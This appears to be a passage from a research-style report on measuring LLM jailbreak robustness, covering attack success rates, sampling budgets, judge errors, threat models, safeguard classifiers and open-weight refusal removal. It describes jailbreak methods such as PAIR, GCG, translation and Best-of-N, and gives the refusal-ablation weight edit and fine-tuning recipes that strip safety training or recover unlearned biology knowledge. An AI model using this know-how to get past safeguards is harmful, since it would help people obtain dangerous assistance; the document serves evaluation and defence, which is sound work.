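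Monteuuis and colleagues began with a complaint about prompts that worked only 5 times in 10, although the method behind them had a published success rate of 80 percent. They then ran four attacks on five open models and counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge called it harmful ten times in a row. This requirement lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with using a single verdict. For PAIR, the rate fell from 96 to 80 percent.

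This result is weaker evidence than it appears. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, the fall disappeared. The fall had come from changes in the judge's verdicts, so the experiment gives little information about how often the target model would refuse on a second try. It does show that a judge whose verdicts vary randomly can add many points to a reported success rate.

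Judging errors matter more as the number of attempts grows. Timm and colleagues measured a 2.3 percent rate of false successes, which has little effect on a test with one attempt. But over 100 attempts, a model that never complied would appear to have an ASR@100 of 90 percent if the errors were independent (1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰). A tester with a large budget therefore needs to recheck every apparent success, preferably with a person or a different judge.

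### Expert hours

For human attackers, working time is a more natural budget than the number of attempts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first system took 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so the hours needed are more informative than a pass or fail result. FAR.AI's dollar costs and the compute to 50% risk are the same kind of budget in other units.

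The increase is about fortyfold, but its exact size is uncertain. The 10-minute figure excludes the time someone else spent inventing the public attack. Each figure seems to come from a single search, and luck affects how long a search takes. If an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of work, the search times for two equally robust systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in 20. So the second system was probably harder to break, though the true factor could be much smaller or larger than 40. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert did.

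In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". He also gives figures that limit what can be concluded from the fortyfold rise. One model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Recent models from different providers took from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Companies have concentrated their defences on a few dangerous subjects, so defences may improve greatly in one subject and hardly at all in another.

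AISI tested whether more capable models are harder to fool by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. A straight-line relationship between the two measures accounted for 9.7% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Davies says that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but that the differences were tiny compared with the fortyfold rise.

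AISI and Davies both attribute the improvement mainly to the effort companies put into safeguards, such as separate classifiers that monitor for harmful exchanges. Neither ran an experiment that separates the effect of effort from that of capability. But the model that took 5 hours in biology and 10 minutes elsewhere is good evidence for their view, because its general capability was the same in both tests.

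### Solving a task once in k tries

Repeated attempts raise capability scores by the same arithmetic. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A tester who has made n attempts at a task, with c successes, can estimate the chance of solving it in k attempts with a formula that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021:

pass@k for one task = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

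C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random from the n are all failures. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, pass@10 is 19 percent. The formula only works when n is at least k, so Feng and colleagues needed a different method to predict beyond their measurements.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, and it reliably raises the score at one attempt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) used pass@k to test whether this training also lets a model solve new problems. It compared models' results on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after training. The trained models did better at k = 1, but as k grew into the tens and hundreds, the original models caught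 up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, and that it could reduce the range of problems they could solve.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves each of 100 problems in 20 percent of attempts. After training, it solves 60 of them in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 has risen from 20 to 54 percent, while its pass@20 has fallen from 99 to 60 percent. Training has concentrated the model's successes on some of the problems, making its results more like model D's.

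One reply to Yue and colleagues was that a high pass@k can reflect luck. Many mathematics problems have short numerical answers, and a model that guesses the right number 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of getting it at least once in 256 attempts. Wen and colleagues proposed counting an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained model in their comparison kept its lead at large k.

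Another reply was that the training had been too short. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It then solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

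The results are compatible if short training on familiar problems mainly makes existing solutions more likely, while longer training on new kinds of problems can also add solutions. All the results come from fairly small models, so they don't show what happens in the largest training runs. The dispute also depends on what counts as being able to solve a problem. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* uses success rates as low as one in a hundred or one in a thousand as thresholds. At those rates, a model needs about 69 or 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Such a model is useful to a programmer who can test every answer automatically, but much less useful to someone who must check hundreds of answers by hand.

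### Tokens per attempt

For an agent, the length of each attempt matters as well as the number. The harness usually stops the agent after a fixed number of tokens, and a task may take more than that. Ten attempts of 250,000 tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 2.5 million. But if a task takes at least a million tokens, any number of 250,000-token attempts will fail. A tester who extrapolated from the ten short attempts would wrongly conclude that the model can never do the task.

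The UK AI Security Institute measured the effect of token limits in its cybersecurity tests, allowing up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Its staff spent two weeks improving the harness around one leading model, changing the model's instructions, its command-line tool and the way it organised long tasks. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To solve 25 percent of the tasks, the model needed nearly eight times as many tokens in a harness the institute hadn't optimised as in the best one.

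The size of the gain is slightly uncertain. AISI's main text reports the result on its development tasks, but the chart caption says staff tuned the harness on a separate set. If they tuned and measured on the same tasks, the improvement on new tasks would probably be smaller.

AISI concludes that cybersecurity tests without a specially built harness may underestimate what models can do. A tester can check for this by plotting the success rate against tokens used. If the rate is still rising when the agent reaches the token limit, at least some of the failures are due to the budget, and a user who pays for more tokens should expect a higher score.

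## How the threat model changes the question

The budget is one part of a threat model, and the other parts can also change the result. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate has no clear meaning until the tester has specified every part of the threat model, and that many published comparisons fail for this reason.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with clinical trials. Suppose 65 percent of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40 percent of those on the old one. Doctors use these figures to estimate how patients in general would do. If the researchers had measured survival after two years for one drug and three for the other, the comparison would not show which drug was better, however many patients took part.

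An ASR is also an estimate, and the threat model defines the quantity it estimates. In their framework, a threat model has three parts:

- a rule that says which answers count as harmful
- a distribution of goals, meaning the requests that attackers would make and how common each is
- conditions, such as the attacker's access, information and resources.

The true rate is then the probability that an attack allowed by the conditions, on a request drawn from the distribution, gets an answer that breaks the rule. Testers can't observe this rate directly, so they use a list of test prompts in place of the distribution and a judge in place of the rule.

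Two measured rates support a comparison if the true rates are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each measured rate is a good estimate of its true rate (measurement validity). Confidence intervals don't establish either condition, because they only account for sampling noise.

Poorly chosen prompts can make a jailbreak evaluation invalid. In a large study, Chu and colleagues used 160 prompts that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. The study reported success rates above 80 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts in the political activities category. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in that category, they found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that the policy clearly allows. A high success rate on such prompts is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.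 Validity also suffers when a judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

These conditions apply to comparisons of rates. A red team that only wants to show that a failure is possible needs just one good example.

### One answer against 392

Their main example of an unsound comparison comes from Huang and colleagues, who proposed an attack called Generation Exploitation that leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89 percent for their attack and 31 percent for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

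The GCG test ran 500 search steps and then sampled one answer using the final suffix. The paper's own attack sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking of the 392. The 31 percent therefore estimates how often one answer is harmful, while the 89 percent estimates how often at least one of 392 is. With that many attempts, a request that works 1 percent of the time will almost always work at least once.

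GCG's greater use of computation doesn't justify comparing one of its answers with 392 from Generation Exploitation. By the count that Ehghaghi and colleagues used, one step of GCG takes about as much computation as 50 answers, so 500 steps take as much as 25,000. An attacker who had already run those steps could sample another 391 answers for less than 2 percent more computation, and would have no reason to stop after one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produced along the way. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but the two published figures don't show that it is.

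They also tested how much an attacker gains from repetition alone. They sent the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues to the smaller Llama 2 chat model without any jailbreak and sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 percent of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues tested had reached 88 percent on that model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap means little, and prompts that were never harmful inflate the 83 percent. Still, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should show that it beats sending the plain request the same number of times.

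### Access and knowledge of the defence

An attacker's access determines which searches are possible. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients and run GCG. Some providers return next-token probabilities along with the text. These aren't enough to compute a gradient, but they show whether a change to the prompt made an agreeing first word more likely, even while the model still refuses. If an attacker sees only text, two refusals may look the same even though one was much closer to a success, so the attacker has to rely on a judge to grade each reply, as PAIR does.

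An attacker with text-only access to the target may also have the weights of a different model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, built on the target itself, from transfer attacks, built on another model. A closed model may face more effective transfer attacks if a closely related model has open weights, and a threat model that specifies only "text access" doesn't account for this.

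An attack's success rate also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. Nasr and colleagues' attacker model succeeded more often against MELON once it had a description of the defence. Its success rate without the description applies only to attackers who don't know how MELON works, and a company can't count on attackers lacking that knowledge for long after it publishes or sells a defence. Some developers avoid relying on secrecy where they can. Anthropic, for example, publishes its models' system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and doesn't treat their disclosure as a security failure.

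### One harmful answer or a reusable attack

Some attackers want one answer, while others want a method that they can use again and again. Let x(a, r) be 1 if attack a works on request r and 0 if it doesn't. A tester can then measure two quantities:

reach of the best attack = largest value, over all a, of the average of x(a, r) over requests

share of requests broken = average, over all r, of the largest value of x(a, r) over attacks

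A search for universal jailbreaks measures reach, the share of requests that a single attack breaks, while the usual attack success rate (ASR) measures the share that at least one attack breaks. The best attack's reach can never exceed the share broken, because every request it breaks also counts towards that share. But the share broken can be much larger. If each of 100 requests can be broken only by its own specially written prompt, the best attack has a reach of 1 percent, but an attacker with all the prompts can break every request.

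An attacker who wants one piece of propaganda needs to break only one request. A project that needs ten particular answers is harder, because without a reusable attack, the attacker has to run a new search for each answer and may get stuck at the first request the search can't break. Franco's tree search broke 5 percent of requests on Claude Fable 5, and at that rate such a project would almost certainly fail.

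Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that scores breadth separately from three other properties: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. The scale rates a jailbreak 0 if it gives attackers nothing new, however broad it is.

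Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe. The same jailbreak would add nothing today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model's answer is the same in both cases, and an ordinary ASR would count each as one success. The scale is an early draft, and a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own products has an interest in low ratings. Under the proposed rules, reviewers may raise a calculated level but may not lower it. This helps only if the scores used to calculate the level are fair.

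### The model and the filters around it

Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a cybersecurity request triggers them, the less capable Opus 4.8 handles it instead. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 far outperforms Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because of this fallback. A cybersecurity test of Fable 5 with its classifiers on therefore largely measures what Opus 4.8 can do.

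Testing a model with its classifiers in place is the right way to predict what an ordinary customer can do. To find out what somebody could do after getting past the classifiers, a tester needs the model without them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that assesses models before release, asks developers for a version as close as possible to the one they will deploy and another without safety filters or safety training.

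Filters can also change after launch. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It later changed the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. Biology tests run in launch week and after that change evaluate different systems, so a result needs a date and a description of the safeguards.

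The tester also has to know what the filters are meant to block. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse to develop exploits, but it is willing to let the model find software flaws that other widely available models can find. If a judge counts every flaw the model finds as a jailbreak, the jailbreak rate partly measures how the judge's standard differs from Anthropic's policy.

### Open weights

A developer can remove dangerous knowledge from a model, train it to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and ban users who misuse it. Filters and bans work only while the developer controls access. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without filters and retrain it to stop refusing. The jailbreak rate is then a poor measure of misuse risk because an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, so the relevant limit is what the model can do without its refusals.

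People already routinely use open-weight models whose refusals have been removed. Franco used two such Qwen models to write the attacks on Claude, so that the attacker model wouldn't refuse. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing models under this kind of modification, treats the problem as urgent because leading developers of closed models have warned that their models may be reaching dangerous levels of capability, and open-weight models are only several months behind.

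Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, describe software from FAR.AI that removes a model's refusals and tests it before and after. It uses two methods. One is fine-tuning, which here means a short round of extra training on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The other, refusal ablation, needs no training. The program records the model's average internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and takes the difference as a "refusal direction" r. It then changes every weight matrix W that writes to the model's internal state:

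W′ = W − r(rᵀW)/‖r‖²

Multiplying both sides by rᵀ gives rᵀW′ = 0, so the edited matrices can't write anything in the refusal direction.

Dombrowski and colleagues measure knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on subjects related to weapons and cyberattacks. They take the option to which the model gives the highest probability, so a model can't hide its knowledge by refusing. They measure compliance with separate open-ended questions, 283 of them on biological weapons, and define

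effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the increase in this product when the refusals are removed. These are the biology results for Meta's Llama 3 models, with the gap calculated for fine-tuning:

| Parameters | Accuracy, original | Compliance, original | Compliance, fine-tuned | Compliance, ablated | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 67% | 0.32 |
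| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 85% | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 98% | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 99% | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | not done | 0.65 |

Accuracy hardly changed once the models stopped refusing, so safety training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge. Fine-tuning made the models worse at harmless questions. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on a trivia test fell from 93 to 70 percent after fine-tuning, but only to 92 percent after ablation.

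Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals by accident. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 50 safe answers raised its compliance with requests about biological weapons from 0 to 74 percent, although many answers in that dataset are refusals of harmful requests. A company that adapts an open model for its own product could remove its refusals without noticing.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. That is broadly right for these two families, but the gap grows both when a model is more capable and when the original model refuses more. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the biology gap under ablation rises from about 0.10 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 72 billion, and roughly three fifths of that increase comes from the larger original model refusing more often. Someone deciding whether to release weights should look at the capability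 that remains after the refusals are removed, which rises from 0.60 to 0.82 over the same range.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that even that figure is a rough proxy. The knowledge questions are harmless in themselves, and a model that can pick the right option may be unable to guide someone through the real work. A model that guesses at random also gets about a quarter of them right.

### Fine-tuning as a test for hidden capability

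Some developers try to train a model to forget the knowledge itself, a process called unlearning. A tester then needs to know whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which had been trained with eight unlearning methods to forget hazardous biology. They used five attacks that change only the prompt, including GCG and PAIR, and six tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or internal activations.

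The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods. Random guessing scores 25 percent.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

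A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed almost all of the knowledge. TAR resisted tampering much better, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation, lowering its score on one test from 0.78 to 0.12.

Each fine-tuning attack took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

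Most likely, the biology knowledge was still in the weights and a small change made it accessible again. Some of the fine-tuning texts were biology papers, so relearning could explain part of the gain, but 128 examples are unlikely to contain the answers to a third of the test.

Che and colleagues also propose tampering as a test for closed models, because it may reveal weaknesses that testers' prompts have missed. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. When the UK AI Security Institute tried private attacks that most of the team couldn't see, the same was true for 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of what other attacks could recover in most cases, but it isn't a guaranteed upper limit. All 65 models also came from one small original model.

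The estimate can also be far too pessimistic for a closed model. A provider that monitors every exchange may stop nearly all misuse, even if one training step would remove the model's refusals. The fine-tuning result matters most if someone might steal the weights or the provider lets customers fine-tune the model.

### Two results for Claude Fable 5

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 among 1,500 attacks, while Franco reported a success rate of 2.72 percent. Both results can be true because FAR.AI measured how broadly reusable attacks worked, whereas Franco's attacker wrote new prompts for each request.

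Franco's figure is also a rate per attempt, pooled over tree search and persuasion. At least one of the two attacks succeeded on between 5.0 and 5.4 percent of requests, about twice the per-attempt rate.

The choice of requests also matters. Fable 5's rate was 21.7 percent on misinformation, which FAR.AI left out, but only 0.28 percent on cybersecurity. The two studies support each other on cybersecurity, because tree search would have broken far more than 4 requests if it could easily have found a wording that works on most such requests.

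The systems may not have been the same either. Franco sent prompts through a hosted gateway and says the study didn't model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring. Many prompts to Fable 5 got an empty reply. If the system had been passing cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, their success rate should have been closer to the 9.24 percent Franco measured on that model. Franco therefore probably tested a setup in which blocked requests got no answer.

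Anthropic makes a third claim, that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 after the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying. It defines a universal jailbreak as a method that can "very broadly bypass the model's safeguards". FAR.AI's definition sets a threshold of 75 percent of the requests in one domain. An attack that worked on 60 percent of cybersecurity requests and nothing else would fall short of that threshold, but whether it bypasses the safeguards "very broadly" is a matter of opinion.

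Franco's result is more relevant to a social media company worried about misinformation, while FAR.AI's is more useful to an official worried about biological weapons, because Franco had no separate category for them.

### A proposed standard for biological safeguards

Agreeing on the threat model before testing would prevent many of these mismatches. In 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI published a proposal for one field, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Its seven recommendations would settle several matters in advance:

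- Developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report results for each category of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless prompts.
- They would report in a standard form how easily somebody can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when that happens.
- They would assess each major deployment separately, since a company may sell one model with different safeguards to different customers.
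- They would state how the requirements tighten as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse, and how they reassess the safeguards after new findings.
- They would offer vetted scientists special access as models become more capable, with extra oversight where they relax the restrictions.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have to report on Fable 5's biology safeguards again after changing the classifier. A buyer could then see whether blocking fewer scientists had let more attacks succeed. Reporting false alarms would also expose safeguards that block every question about biology.

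GovAI also sketches how assessors might combine the results into "safeguard levels", which would show whether a deployment is adequate against different kinds of attacker. This is better than a single score, because safeguards that stop a curious student may not stop a well-funded laboratory. But two companies could reach the same level with very different tests unless the standard also fixes the attacker's access, budget and number of attempts. Developers could also train on the shared benchmarks.

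The proposal is a technical report without formal peer review, and its authors describe the wider framework as preliminary. They note that current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. For open-weight models, neither would restrain someone running a private copy, so an assessor would have to judge the model by what it can do after its refusals have been removed.

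## How the definition of success changes the result

Two testers who agree on the attacker's goal, access and budget can still report different attack success rates for the same answers. Suppose someone asks the phishing bot for a fake login page, and it replies only with a paragraph on why such pages fool people. A judge that checks for refusals would count this as a successful attack, but one that checks for a usable page would not. If the judge's standard doesn't match what the tester wants to know, the rate fails the condition of measurement validity that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparisons.

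### Four kinds of judge

The judge that needs the least compute is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot help". A program counts an answer as a success if it contains none of them. This method always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it can't distinguish a harmful answer from a useless one. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), such a list agreed with the reference labels on only 56 percent of 200 answers. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), another list matched the majority view of three experts on 62 of 100 answers and counted 53.2 percent of the failed attacks as successes.

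A trained classifier is a model that has learned this one task from labelled answers. The HarmBench classifier, built from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, is a common choice. Anyone can download it and repeat a measurement, but it may misjudge answers unlike those in its training data.

Many testers instead have a general chat model grade the answer, using the request and a written scoring guide. GPT-4 with a guide agreed with the experts on 92 percent of the 100 answers they labelled, and counted 4.8 percent of the failed attacks as successes. Results can change with the model and the wording of the guide, and some models refuse to grade harmful text.

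Human judges provide the reference for the other three kinds, but they are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. In one set of 400 answers, three people labelled each answer, and their agreement score was 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that a judge should not count every non-refusal as a success, because an attacker wants useful information. They cited a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43 percent of the time on GPT-4. The evidence for that claim included the opening of an answer that looked like bomb-making instructions. When they repeated the attack and read the complete answers, they found no usable information on explosives.

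Their scoring guide, StrongREJECT, asks a general model whether the answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two marks run from 1 to 5, and the program rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Then:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest marks for both specificity and convincingness. An answer marked 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2, or 0.5.

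Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers on the same scale. Matching the answers against a list of refusal phrases gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings, while StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were each within about 0.01 of those ratings on average. Phrase matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

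Souly and colleagues suspected that many jailbreaks make a model less capable, so they tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin complies without a jailbreak, so adding one can change only the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that best stopped other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. A jailbreak can therefore have a high success rate by the refusal-phrase standard partly because it replaces refusals with nonsense.

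Usefulness is a good standard for requests about weapons or hacking, but it doesn't suit every kind of harm. A threatening letter can hurt its recipient even if it contains no useful information.

### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the judge can change a ranking of attacks. They tried eight attacks on 50 requests with three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B). Their judges were a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the StrongREJECT guide, which counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

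Four of the attacks are new here. Translation puts each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and translates the answers back into English. DeepInception wraps the request in layers of a science fiction story. AutoDAN breeds prompts by combining and mutating the best ones. The in-context attack places 20 examples of answered harmful questions before the request. These are the average success rates over the three models:

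| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
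| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation was the best attack when success was judged by refusal phrases or by the classifier, and the worst when it was judged by Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna answers that a scoring model had selected and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, apparently because Vicuna took translation to be its task. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase, and it repeats the harmful words of the request, which may have misled the classifier.

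The judges can't be ranked from lenient to strict, because the classifier counted far more successes than Qwen3 for translation but none for DeepInception. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. The answers they read are good evidence that the refusal phrases and the classifier are wrong about translation, but not that Qwen3 is right about the other attacks.

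There is some reason to doubt the scores from Qwen3, the judge. It gave persuasion a perfect score on all 50 requests put to Vicuna, which is surprising for answers from such a small model. The scoring guide tells the judge to give the higher mark when in doubt, and each score is the highest given to any of five answers. The same Qwen3 model also wrote the persuasive prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues then changed how many attempts two of the attacks could make on Vicuna, with Qwen3 as the judge throughout. Originally, rewriting ran five searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception got one answer per request. Rewriting had a success rate of 64 percent, compared with 32 percent for DeepInception. When both attacks were allowed at most five answers, DeepInception rose to 66 percent and rewriting fell to 16. The smaller budget may explain rewriting's drop, but the change from five starting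 points to one may also have contributed, because a single search is more likely to get stuck on a poor line of revision.

They also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack and sampled 100 answers to each. The success rate was 100 percent when judged by refusal phrases, 80 percent by the classifier and 50 percent by Qwen3. After reading the answers themselves, they informally estimated it at about 42 percent. With one answer per request, all three judges had given a rate of zero. Repeated sampling therefore probably did expose real failures, but judging by refusal phrases roughly doubled their apparent number, partly because it accepted incoherent text that contained words from the request.

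Nguyen and colleagues say that three small models and 50 requests can't show how deployed systems behave. They didn't repeat the full experiment or check Qwen3's verdicts systematically against human labels, the attacks had unequal budgets, and some details of how answers were selected are missing. They therefore don't claim statistical significance or a general ranking of attacks. Sampling noise could easily reorder attacks that are a few points apart, but it can't explain the 93-point gap on the translation attack.

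### False positives when one success is enough

A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts, so they inflate the measured success rate much more for attacks that make many attempts than for those that make few. If a judge wrongly marks 1 percent of failed answers as successes, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 39.5 percent of requests after 50 attempts at each.

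A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Attack X makes one attempt at each of 100 requests and truly succeeds on 30. Attack Y makes 50 attempts at each request and truly succeeds on 10. The judge recognises every real success but wrongly counts 1 percent of failed attempts as successes.

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per request | 1 | 50 |
| Requests truly broken | 30 | 10 |
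| Requests counted by mistake | 0.7 | 35.5 |
| Reported ASR | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Y breaks a third as many requests as the other attack, and more than three quarters of its reported successes are false, yet it appears to be the better attack. To keep a useless attack's false success rate below 5 percent with 50 attempts per request, the judge would have to mark no more than about one failed answer in 1,000 as a success.

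Errors do less damage when they cluster on a few requests, as do real successes. But an attack that uses the judge's score to guide its search may make errors more common by finding answers that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found such a reversal in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The Best-of-N attack makes random changes to the letters of a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks. When the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest rate.

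Their title refers to a wider result. They collected human labels for 6,642 answers, balanced the numbers of harmful and harmless ones, and found that four common judges did little better than guessing. However, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, so the test left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore understates the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers. It is more relevant to attacks with large budgets, because those attacks collect the kind of answer that judges tend to misclassify. The paper also contradicts itself on whether 22 or 78 percent of the labelled answers were harmful.

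Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before declaring a success. In the example with 50 attempts and a 1 percent error rate, requiring two flagged answers instead of one cuts a useless attack's false success rate from 39.5 to 8.9 percent. But the tester would then miss requests on which the attack succeeded only once. Adding more judges is less reliable, because the judges in this study sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict.

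### Checking judges against people

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority view of three people on 596 answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that the people also called harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged. The last column follows from Gao's figures:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of answers flagged |
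|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

A tester could report a success rate of 3 percent or 53 percent for the same answers. The three general models missed so many harmful answers that they would make almost any system look safer than it is. But these models are small, Gao gave them one short instruction without tuning it, and the classifier had the advantage of being tested on a dataset its own developers had built to validate it. Gao also found that adding harmless text around a harmful answer changed many of the general models' verdicts.

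Gao suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. For the classifier, this gives 44 percent, close to the 45 percent that people found. For Qwen2.5 7B, the adjustment lowers a figure that is already far too low.

Precision also depends on how common real successes are. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16 percent of the harmless answers. If only 1 percent of a robust model's answers were harmful, the classifier would flag about 17 percent at the same error rates, and Gao's correction would reduce that only to 14. Nguyen and colleagues give an equation for the reported rate that leads to a better correction:

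true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In this example, the formula recovers the true rate of 1 percent. It works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers, and they may not be. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), the HarmBench classifier flagged just 0.3 percent of 12 million answers from a small Qwen model, so it can't have wrongly flagged 16 percent of the harmless ones. Another judge, Granite, flagged 4.4 percent of the same answers. A tester therefore needs people to label a sample of the answers from the test itself.

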